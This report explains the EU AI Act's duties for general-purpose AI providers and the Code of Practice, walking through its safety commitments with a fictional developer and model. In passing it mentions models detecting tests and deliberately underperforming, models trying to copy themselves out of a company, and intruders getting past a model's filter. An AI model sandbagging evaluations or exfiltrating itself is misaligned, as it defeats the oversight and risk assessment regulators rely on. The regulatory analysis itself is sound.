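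A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The European Commission expects this only when the change is significant, and its indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold for presuming that a new model poses systemic risk. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of that systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A company that exceeds the applicable limit when modifying a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55.

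The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large at present. As intended, the rule spares thousands of companies that adapt models for ordinary business. But it may miss dangerous modifications, because removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than giving it new abilities. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still argue that a small but dangerous change makes the modifier a provider.

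The guidelines also describe when a model counts as being on the EU market. Offering it through an app, a download or a programming interface is enough. Some uses inside a company also count, which became important in autumn 2026. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider instead.

These guidelines date from 18 July 2025, according to both the document and the European Commission page that hosts it, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mayer Brown (2026) gives 18 July 2026, which is probably an error, as no revised version has been found. The AI Office has since published a separate document answering further questions about definitions, modifications and incidents, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations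 for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

### Later deadlines, and the separate rules for high-risk systems

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect them to retrain a model where that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but they must disclose and justify any resulting gaps in compliance.

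The extension may also cover later versions of a model. The Commission treats everything a provider builds from the same main training run as one model, and applies the 2027 deadline to a qualifying model throughout its life. A company that launched a model in June 2025 and has kept improving it from the same training run would therefore seem to have until August 2027 to comply, however much the product has changed, while a company that released a model from a new training run that September had to comply from the day of release.

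The duties of model developers do not depend on the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. If a recruitment firm uses a large language model to build software that ranks job applicants, the firm is responsible for the ranking system and the model's developer is responsible for the model. The 2026 amendment postponed the firm's deadline, but the developer's duties have applied since August 2025.

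## 2024 to 2025: how the Code of Practice was written and what signing it does

According to Taylor Wessing (2025), Article 56 of the AI Act required codes of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began to apply. If no code was ready by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself and apply them to every provider. AI companies therefore had some reason to take part in the drafting even if they disliked the idea of a code.

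EU law regulates how standards bodies work but has no rules on how to write a code of practice, as Torchio and Goodger (2025) point out in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The Commission could largely design the process as it liked.

### Thirteen experts and more than a thousand participants

The AI Office started work in July 2024 and appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows that one group covered transparency and copyright and the other three covered safety and security. AI companies commented on drafts but did not write them. Academics, civil society groups, copyright holders and member states also commented. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written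 submissions and 40 workshops.

The second draft came out on 19 December 2024. The third was due in mid-February 2025 but was delayed by at least a month. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from early 2025, says the chairs delayed it to work in the feedback and make the text legally robust. Participants then had until 30 March to comment. The final text appeared on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties began.

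### The changes that mattered for safety

One of the most disputed questions was which risks a company must look for. The first draft listed six systemic risks. The second draft split the list in two, with nuclear risks and loss of oversight among the "systemic risks" and threats to infrastructure, fundamental rights and public security among "additional risks for consideration". Critics objected that this made it optional to look for serious problems such as large-scale discrimination. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports their objection, since it mentions fundamental rights and public security without ranking them below other risks.

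The third draft kept the split and gave the lower tier a weaker name, "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". According to Torchio and Goodger, the final version dropped the tiers. Signatories must also analyse whether other risks, such as major accidents, child sexual abuse material or harm to mental health, are systemic. Some difference in treatment probably remains, because each company judges for itself whether these other risks are systemic. Torchio and Goodger welcome the change but want the next revision to add discrimination to the list.

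The drafters also had to decide who should test the models, which Article 55 leaves open. AI providers often preferred to assess themselves, while civil society groups pressed for compulsory external assessment, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*. The final text kept external assessment, requiring it for new models with systemic risk and giving evaluators free access to the most capable versions.

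The Code has an exception for models that are "similarly safe" to ones that already comply. Torchio and Goodger think companies may seldom use it, because companies have an incentive to present each release as different from the last. That seems optimistic, because a company can advertise a model as far more capable and still argue that it is just as safe.

Torchio and Goodger list whistleblower protection and adequacy assessments for providers among the other safeguards cut in the last round, and they want the whistleblower protection restored. Employees may know of a danger well before the AI Office receives any document about it, and the Office's confidential reporting channel does not by itself stop an employer from retaliating against them.

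Companies, particularly foreign ones, opposed strict measures on risk and copyright and repeatedly said they might not sign. This threat gave them leverage because a voluntary code achieves little if the leading developers don't sign it. US officials also tried to influence the text. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, reported in April 2025 that industry had privileged access to Commission meetings and had its own workshops.

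It is hard to tell which pressure led to which cut, because the last months of drafting were also the least open. Experts in the working groups complained that the Commission had become less transparent around the time of the third draft. Torchio and Goodger still judge that the Commission managed most of the process skilfully, and they call the result an acceptable compromise.

### Why signing creates no presumption of conformity

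Lawyers disagree about the effect of signing. The French law firm UGGC Avocats wrote on Mondaq that signatories should benefit from a "presumption of compliance". *The AI Act's GPAI Code* likewise describes a presumption of conformity that begins once the AI Office finds a code adequate. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the law firm DLA Piper on Technology's Legal Edge, says that signing creates no such presumption. The European Parliament's research service agrees with DLA Piper, and says that only harmonised standards create one.

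The wording of the Act shows that the second view is correct. In Article 55(2), as it appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the first sentence lets providers rely on codes for the time being. The second grants the presumption of conformity and mentions only harmonised standards. The third covers providers that use neither a code nor a standard. Article 53(4) has the same structure for the basic duties of all GPAI providers.

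The European Commission (2025) reads both articles this way in its guidelines, where it contrasts codes with standards on this point. The Code's statement of objectives also says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". That phrase alone would not decide the question, because a presumption is not conclusive either and an authority can rebut it. The stronger evidence is that the legislators attached the presumption to standards one sentence after dealing with codes.

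Suppose that a signatory follows every security measure in the Code and someone still steals its model. If the company had met a harmonised standard on security, the Commission would have to prove that the protection was inadequate. Without such a standard, the company can offer its adherence to the Code as evidence, and the Commission decides how much weight to give it. That weight may be considerable, because the Commission has assessed the Code as adequate and would have difficulty explaining to the Court of Justice why a company that did everything in it had broken the law. This may be why some lawyers speak of a presumption, although the Act does not grant one for following the Code.

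Signing also does not fulfil the duties that the Code leaves out, such as notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk or publishing a summary of the training content.

### What signing changes in practice

The Commission says its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code. It also promised that, in the first year, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. This promise had limited practical value because the Commission could not yet impose fines.

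Signatories also gain some say in how the Code works. They belong to a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research. The task force first met at the end of January 2026, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

A provider that does not sign must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a "gap analysis", which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code, so a provider that does not sign may still have to work through the Code in detail. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works.

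*The AI Act's GPAI Code* raises the opposite possibility, that companies might not sign because they expect the authorities to pursue signatories first. The Commission's stated policy gives them little reason to expect this, as does *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler infers from the requests, which the Office sent in August 2026, that it expects providers either to have signed the Code or to have complied with its three chapters in another way. If Mätzler is right, the Code is becoming the standard for companies that did not sign it as well.

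Breaking the Code is not in itself a ground for a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, lists four grounds:

- infringing the Act
- failing to answer a request for information, or giving wrong or misleading answers
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested
- refusing access to a model for evaluation

If a signatory skipped an evaluation it had committed to, the Commission would still need to show that the company had infringed Article 55 or that one of the other grounds applied. But the company would have lost its easiest way to prove compliance.

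When the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of commitments made under a code, but Article 101 does not specify how much weight to give them. The guidelines describe them as a possible mitigating factor and refer to commitments that a provider has "implemented", so signing alone should not reduce a fine. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, and there is no published formula for how much adherence to the Code would reduce it.

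A company joins the Code when a senior executive signs a form, and it may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. If it updates the text, it will invite signatories to sign again, so companies could decline a stricter version.

### What official approval adds

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect, the Commission concluded that the Code was adequate. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* explains that the AI Board, which represents the member states, made a separate assessment. The assessments concern the Code's text and do not certify that any company complies. Their main effect is to let signatories use the Code to demonstrate compliance.

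According to the guidelines, Article 56(6) also allows the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act (a binding measure that sets out how to apply a law), which would give the code "general validity within the Union". The Act does not define this phrase.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code* considers two readings of what approving the Code would do. On the broader reading, an approved Code would bind even companies that have not signed it, such as Meta, much as German labour law lets the state extend a collective agreement to employers that never signed it. On the narrower reading, approval would make the Code valid in every member state without forcing anyone to join, as with codes of conduct under the EU's data protection law. The paper finds both readings defensible but prefers the broader one. National authorities enforce data protection law, so it helps if they all recognise the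 same code, but the Commission alone supervises GPAI providers, so the Code does not need approval for that purpose.

Article 55(2), however, suggests that even a Code with general validity would remain optional. It lets providers that do not adhere to "an approved code of practice" show compliance by alternative means, an option that would make little sense if approval made a code compulsory. The argument is not conclusive, since "approved" might refer only to the adequacy assessment. The question is still theoretical. On its page about the Code, the Commission mentions the adequacy assessments but no implementing act, and it still calls the Code voluntary.

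### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories on 9 September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. The Commission does not explain why the list is shorter than a year earlier.

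The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to developers of the most advanced models, so whether they have signed matters more than the total number of signatories. Most of the leading Western developers are on the list, but no leading Chinese developer is, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission allows this, but a company loses the benefits of any chapter it does not sign, so xAI must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The choice is a little surprising because the chapter it signed places the heaviest demands on advanced models.

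Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign any part of the Code. The US administration also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Companies could stay out, as Meta did entirely and xAI did in part, though the prospect of closer scrutiny was clearly meant to encourage them to join.

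### Meta's objection and the Commission's reply

Meta argued that the Code goes beyond the AI Act. Others in the industry had argued during the drafting that it should add nothing to the Act's explicit requirements. Meta's argument has some merit, since signatories commit to external evaluation and to publishing summaries of their risk documents where necessary, neither of which Article 55 mentions. They also commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to proceed with a model.

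The European Commission replies that the Code imposes no obligations and only helps providers meet the ones they already have. This is legally correct, because a company that does not sign can still argue that its own testing satisfies Article 55. The reply is less convincing in practice. The AI Office suggests that non-signatories compare themselves with the Code, and it may question them more closely, so Meta can refuse an external evaluation but should expect to explain why.

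Meta's argument is also limited because an authority has to give terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art" a definite meaning when it applies them to a real model, and anyone who spells out that meaning will include things that the Act does not mention. The useful test for each measure is whether a provider could skip it and still fulfil the legal duty. Internal testing might be enough for a minor update to a well-tested model. Relying on it alone would be much harder to defend for a new model that might help someone make a pathogen, if the company employed no biologists and outside specialists were available.

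Before the final text appeared, *The AI Act's GPAI Code* proposed avoiding the dispute by letting a code include voluntary extras alongside ways to meet the law, provided that the Commission identified the extras and did not enforce them. The Commission instead maintains that nothing in the Code goes beyond the Act. Meta therefore has to argue its case to the AI Office one measure at a time, and it can ask the Court of Justice to review any decision against it.

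## July 2025: what the Code of Practice requires for safety and security

The Code's chapter on safety and security includes external evaluation and criteria for acceptable risk, two of the measures that partly support Meta's complaint. The chapter, part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), is 40 pages long and contains ten commitments, each with more detailed "measures". In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that the AI Act's duties on systemic risk would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects such companies to test and secure their models.

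The chapter spells out the general duties in Article 55 of the AI Act. Its wording is firmer than the G7 code's, using "will" where the G7 code uses "should". Its glossary defines terms such as "appropriate", which means suitable and necessary for assessing or limiting systemic risk, through best practice or something better.

To illustrate how the commitments fit together, suppose that a fictional company called Brightwater is training Tern, its first model above the compute threshold. Tern is unusually good at writing and repairing software. A model that can find flaws to fix them can also find them for attackers, so the company's main worry is cyber offence. Brightwater notifies the Commission on Monday 3 May 2027 and plans to release Tern on 13 September.

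### Writing the Framework

Under Commitment 1, Brightwater must write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits systemic risk. The document has to explain:

- when the company will run lighter tests during development, for instance at set amounts of training compute
- how it decides whether a risk is acceptable
- which safeguards it would need at each level of risk
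- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its decisions to proceed
- who is responsible for what, and how the company updates the document

It must also include, for each risk with defined levels, the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company has to give its assumptions. A company that has forecast when it will reach a dangerous level has less excuse for starting on the safeguards after that date.

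The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. Both limits apply, so Brightwater's deadline is 31 May, not 30 August. The company must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, by 7 June at the latest. A company without a framework could adapt the public-domain sample framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

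After release, the company must reassess its Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it. The reassessment must list any departures from the Framework and the reasons for them. Each new version needs a log of changes, so a company cannot relax a limit without telling the AI Office.

### Identifying the risks

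Commitment 2 requires every signatory to assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes it significantly easier to carry out attacks with such weapons, or makes attacks or accidents worse
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding flaws in software automatically
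- harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company must also draw up its own list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, the concentration of power, and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. The company itself decides which of the listed risks meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

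Hacker and colleagues see this arrangement as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people who wanted equal attention to fundamental rights. They note that the four specified risks are mostly traditional AI safety concerns, and that rights appear there only to a limited extent, under manipulation. A company that never looked at cyber offence would plainly have broken its commitment, but one that looked at discrimination and decided it was not a systemic risk might have kept it.

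For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. Brightwater might describe a gang with little technical skill that uses Tern to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. Under the Code, the company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, but its later tests have to imitate those scenarios.

### Testing, inside and outside the company

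Under Commitment 3, Brightwater analyses each risk. It gathers outside information, such as records of past incidents and interviews with experts, and tests the model. It then maps the steps that could lead to harm and estimates the harm's likelihood and severity. The estimate may be a range of probabilities and costs in euros, but it may also be a word such as "moderate", which makes it hard to compare companies' estimates.

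The Code is stricter about the tests. Results must be accurate and reproducible, and must indicate how the model would behave outside the test. Testers must also draw out the model's full abilities, a process known as elicitation. A model's score may understate its abilities because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. The model may also detect the test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

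At a minimum, the testers must match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the company's scenarios. If Brightwater's scenario involves a gang running Tern for a week with ordinary hacking tools, a ten-minute test is not enough. The testers should have access, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

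Brightwater must also bring in independent external evaluators, meaning ones that have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and are free to reach their own conclusions. This requirement could be hard to meet in a small field, where an evaluator may earn much of its income from a few large developers.

There are two exceptions. One applies if a company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It may then rely on its own tests, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Brightwater opens its call on 1 June, closes it on 28 June and gives the evaluators most of July. This leaves the company six weeks to deal with what they find.

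The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, known as the safe reference model. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, and the new model must meet three conditions:

- it raises no materially different risk scenario
- it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk
- it has no known feature that could be expected to increase the risk materially

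A smaller, cheaper version of Tern might qualify for the exemption, with Tern as the reference model. A successor that was much better at hacking would not qualify on cyber offence, though it might on manipulation. The benchmark condition therefore limits how large a gain in ability a company can advertise while still claiming the exemption.

The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment. The company also needs detailed knowledge of it, so a competitor's closed model will rarely qualify. Models released before the Code's publication can qualify without that assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. This exemption is generous but will become less useful as models improve, because a new model would have to perform no better than one from mid-2025 or earlier. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months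 to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

Testing continues after release. Unless the exemption applies, Brightwater must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of Tern, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning these versions produce. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

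The company must also monitor how the model behaves in use. In July 2026 the AI Office explained to signatories how analysing real usage could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 requires the company to define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four specified risks. These tiers are levels of risk based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a level that the model has not yet reached. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

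Suppose Brightwater bases its tiers for cyber offence on a single test, in which a person with no security training has a week to try to take over a simulated company network using Tern. Brightwater sets the tiers at success rates of 5%, 20% and 50%. Its Framework allows the release of a second-tier model only if safeguards bring the rate below 5%, and prohibits the release of a third-tier model.

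The company must then add a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the test, tests that missed some of its ability, and safeguards that fail. Brightwater chooses five percentage points, so it treats a model as having reached the second tier at 15%.

Brightwater's own testers measure a success rate of 12%. The external evaluators, who have built better tools for the model, reach 17%. Both figures would put Tern in the first tier without the margin, but the margin moves the external result into the second, so Brightwater may not release the model as it is.

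Under the Code, a signatory may continue developing a model or release it only once it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve its safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The Code does not set the 20%, the five points or the test, so another company could put its second tier at 40% and release an identical model without extra safeguards. It would have to explain in its Framework why a 39% success rate was acceptable. The AI Office might find the explanation poor, but the Code contains no number to compare that rate with.

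Competition makes this decision harder. Some frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses that let a developer consider going further if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe system. The reasoning is that one more such model adds little danger when attackers can already use the competitor's. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the limit for all of them.

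The AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, CADE reports. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* adds that the Office set strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

### Safeguards against misuse and theft

Commitment 5 covers safeguards against harmful behaviour and misuse. The Code does not prescribe any particular safeguard, but its examples include filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask for, training the model to refuse certain requests and releasing it in stages. The safeguards a company chooses must withstand people's attempts to get round them.

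Brightwater adds a filter that blocks requests to attack networks, and gives unfiltered access only to security firms it has vetted. In a second round, external testers trying to defeat the filter take over the network in 3% of attempts. That is below the 5% in the Framework, so the company decides to go ahead.

Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes how Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners, partly to give defenders time to adapt, and presents this staged access as the sort of measure the Code suggests.

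Commitment 6 concerns the theft or unauthorised release of the model. The company defines a "Security Goal" stating which attackers it intends to withstand. At a minimum, the goal must cover outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with good attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. It must also cover insiders, including disgruntled staff, planted spies and AI models that try to copy themselves out.

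The Code's description of outside groups excludes states, but companies must also plan for "other expected threat actors". A company therefore has to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service only if it should expect an attack from one. The developer of a leading model surely should, but the Code leaves that judgment to the company.

An appendix lists specific protections. Companies should keep a register of every device that stores the model's weights, encrypt the weights to at least a 256-bit standard, and check at least every six months who has access. They should run background checks on people who could reach the weights, and isolate models so that they cannot escape. A company may replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change to the AI Office. These protections are much more precise than the G7 code's standard of "appropriately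 secure" storage, and an inspector could verify many of them quickly.

A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would have little to gain. The commitment also ends once the company publishes or securely deletes the model's weights.

### Filing the Model Report

Under Commitment 7, Brightwater must prepare a Model Report on Tern before release. Its central part is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. Brightwater must also name the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. One such condition might be a new hacking tool that doubled Tern's success rate.

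The report must contain all test results needed to understand the risks, explain how the testers obtained those results, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples make it harder for a company to show only the favourable cases. The report must also compare the risk with and without safeguards, describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and include any available reports by the external evaluators, subject to confidentiality.

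The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The Code allows only the redactions that national security laws require. This commitment doesn't require the company to wait for the Office to read the report or approve the release.

The Office may receive most of the report after the model's release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 more business days, provided that it files an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the full test results. Brightwater could therefore release Tern on 13 September and supply those results on 4 October, after three weeks of public use.

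A company must update the report if something materially undermines its justification, such as an incident or a new ability. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for this, but if the company itself changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. The company must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

A company must also supply a new version of the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. It does not have to if the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model is similarly safe for every identified risk. Tern's next report would be due in March 2028.

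### Who is responsible, and how a study fills in the answer

Commitment 8 requires the company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate. One arrangement is sufficient under the Code where it suits the risks: a board committee oversees, executives such as the head of research manage the risks, a chief risk officer monitors, and a chief auditor provides assurance. The monitoring executive must not also run research or product development.

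Companies must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Possible signs of such a culture include staff who feel able to raise concerns and a company that does not retaliate against whistleblowers, but these are not separate commitments.

Words such as "suitable" and "healthy" leave much undefined. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret the commitment and what providers should prioritise. It focuses on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification.

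The study applies the ordinary methods of EU legal interpretation, which consider a provision's wording, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose. It also uses the principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (that a rule should have practical effect). It then compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities and a detailed checklist.

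The choice of method can affect the outcome. Suppose Brightwater appoints a chief risk officer who has no role in product development but receives a large bonus if products launch on time. On a literal reading, the officer meets the separation condition. But the surrounding text counts against the bonus, because the measure on risk culture mentions incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. The purpose of the rule also counts against it, because an officer who loses money by delaying a launch is a poor check on launches.

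A study does not amend the Code, and a company may disagree with its checklist. But signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with AI Office guidance, and a company that departs from a checklist the Commission has published should expect to be asked why. Lawyers and compliance staff will probably treat the checklist as the safe option, as they would guidance from a financial regulator.

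The Commission has published other work on terms that the chapter leaves open. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study issued by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the part that standard safety tests can play in the tests in Commitment 3. On 4 November 2025, the Commission issued a template for reporting serious incidents, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

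### Reporting an incident and keeping records

Commitment 9 turns Article 55's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into numbers of days, which run from the moment the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
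- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

These deadlines are in calendar days, unlike most of the deadlines for documents, and a company may miss them only in exceptional circumstances. It must report once it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm, even if it has no proof.

On 10 November 2027, a customer shows Brightwater that intruders got past Tern's filter and used the model to break into a haulage firm. The attack took place in October, but the reporting deadline runs from the day the company learned of Tern's part in it, so the first report is due by 15 November. If the intruders had permanently disabled a power grid's control systems, it would be due by 12 November.

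The initial report covers what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. A full analysis of the cause can follow. Until the incident is resolved, the company must report again at least every four weeks. If Brightwater filed the first report on the last permitted day, the next is due by 13 December. Brightwater fixes the filter and reassesses the risk by 20 December, so its final report is due within 60 days of that date, by 18 February 2028.

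The break-in also gives Brightwater grounds to update its Model Report and reassess its Framework. A near miss can also be grounds for both, even though the company need not report it as a serious incident. If the filter had failed but the haulage firm had stopped the intruders in time, Brightwater would still have to consider whether its justification for releasing Tern remained valid.

The company must keep its incident records for at least five years. Under Commitment 10, it must keep technical documentation, including detailed accounts of its tests and safeguards, for at least ten years after the model's release. It must also be able to show the AI Office its key decisions about risk and its reasons for choosing particular methods.

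A company must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. It does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model.

### How far each commitment fixes conduct

The commitments on the Framework, the Model Report, incidents and records (1, 7, 9 and 10) mainly specify which documents a company must produce and when, so they leave it the least discretion. The AI Office can tell from its own files whether Brightwater's Framework arrived by 7 June, and a missed deadline would be hard to dispute. Outsiders cannot check this unless the company or the Office publishes the dates.

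Commitments 2, 3 and 8, on identifying risks, analysing them and allocating responsibility, mostly concern method. An inspector could establish whether Brightwater considered all four specified risks, brought in external evaluators and gave them 20 business days. Only an expert could judge whether the evaluators had matched the skill of a criminal gang, but two experts who disagreed would still be applying the same standard.

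The company has the most freedom in deciding what risk is acceptable and which safeguards are enough (Commitments 4, 5 and 6). Security is a partial exception because the Code sets a minimum range of attackers to defend against and lists protections. For the rest, the company sets its own limit and judges whether it has met it. This freedom affects the stricter commitments too, since a company can file a complete Model Report on time that justifies a lax limit.

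### The argument over limits that companies set themselves

The main reason for this discretion is that the science is immature. In the chapter's recitals, signatories recognise that finding the most effective ways to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes risk management for general-purpose AI as being at an early stage, and says that not every method will suit every developer.

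In Tern's test results, the same model scored 12% with one set of testers and 17% with another, so a legal limit of 20% would mean little unless the law also specified the network, the tools and the time allowed. If it did, developers could train their models to do well or badly on that particular test. A fixed limit could also be out of date within a year. Requiring companies to use methods that are at least "state of the art" lets the standard rise without a new text.

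Uncertainty can equally be an argument for stricter limits. The recitals also endorse the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not allow a complete assessment of a risk, but they conclude from it only that companies should consider current trends when they identify risks. The same principle would favour lower thresholds and wider margins where tests are poor if it were applied to decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, but companies have a commercial interest in higher thresholds and narrower margins.

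Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that the AI Office has to enforce against definitions that are hard to compare and that it has little power over. Companies decide what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena argues that nobody compels them to disclose that these are choices, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

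Signatories must justify their criteria in the Framework and keep records of key decisions for the AI Office, so the point about disclosure is overstated for them. The point about comparison is better, because Brightwater's 20% and a competitor's "high" tier might describe the same danger or very different ones, and the Code does not require companies to express them in common terms.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) worry that giving providers broad discretion and letting industry help write standards could weaken the limits on AI systems that act on their own. But they also acknowledge that the Code requires extensive measures against misuse, which gets relatively little attention in the Act itself.

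The glossary partly supports their worry. It defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best, so if the whole industry were careless, the standard would fall. The term "state of the art" partly corrects for this, because it means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. An academic laboratory with a better test could therefore raise the standard for every signatory, if the AI Office insisted on it.

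Companies may have their own reason to want a more detailed Code. The *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code requires measurable tiers but gives too little guidance on how to turn them into a working risk management system. A developer without a large safety team can follow every heading in the chapter and still not know whether 20% is a sensible place to set a tier.

The AI Office could partly address both complaints by standardising the tests before the limits. It has begun doing so for cyber offence. In November 2026 the consultancy Capgemini began leading a consortium that will model cyber risks and build evaluation tools for the Office, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. Companies would still choose their own thresholds. But if Brightwater and its competitor had to run the same test, the Office could compare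 their 20% and 40% thresholds directly and ask the competitor why it accepts twice the risk.

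## 2024 to 2026: the G7 code gains a public reporting system

Under the G7 code's reporting system, companies publish their answers to a common questionnaire, and no regulator assesses those answers. By contrast, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice send their safety documents to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary.

When the G7 leaders approved the code in October 2023, they had no way to find out who followed it. Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024, and the ministers met in Trento on 15 March. In a declaration quoted by CAIDP, they promised to introduce tools for "monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct" by organisations that commit to it voluntarily. They gave the job to the OECD.

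The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from businesses, academics and civil society groups. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The participants included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutes and firms that audit AI systems. The pilot tested how well the questionnaire worked and did not test the participants' safety practices.

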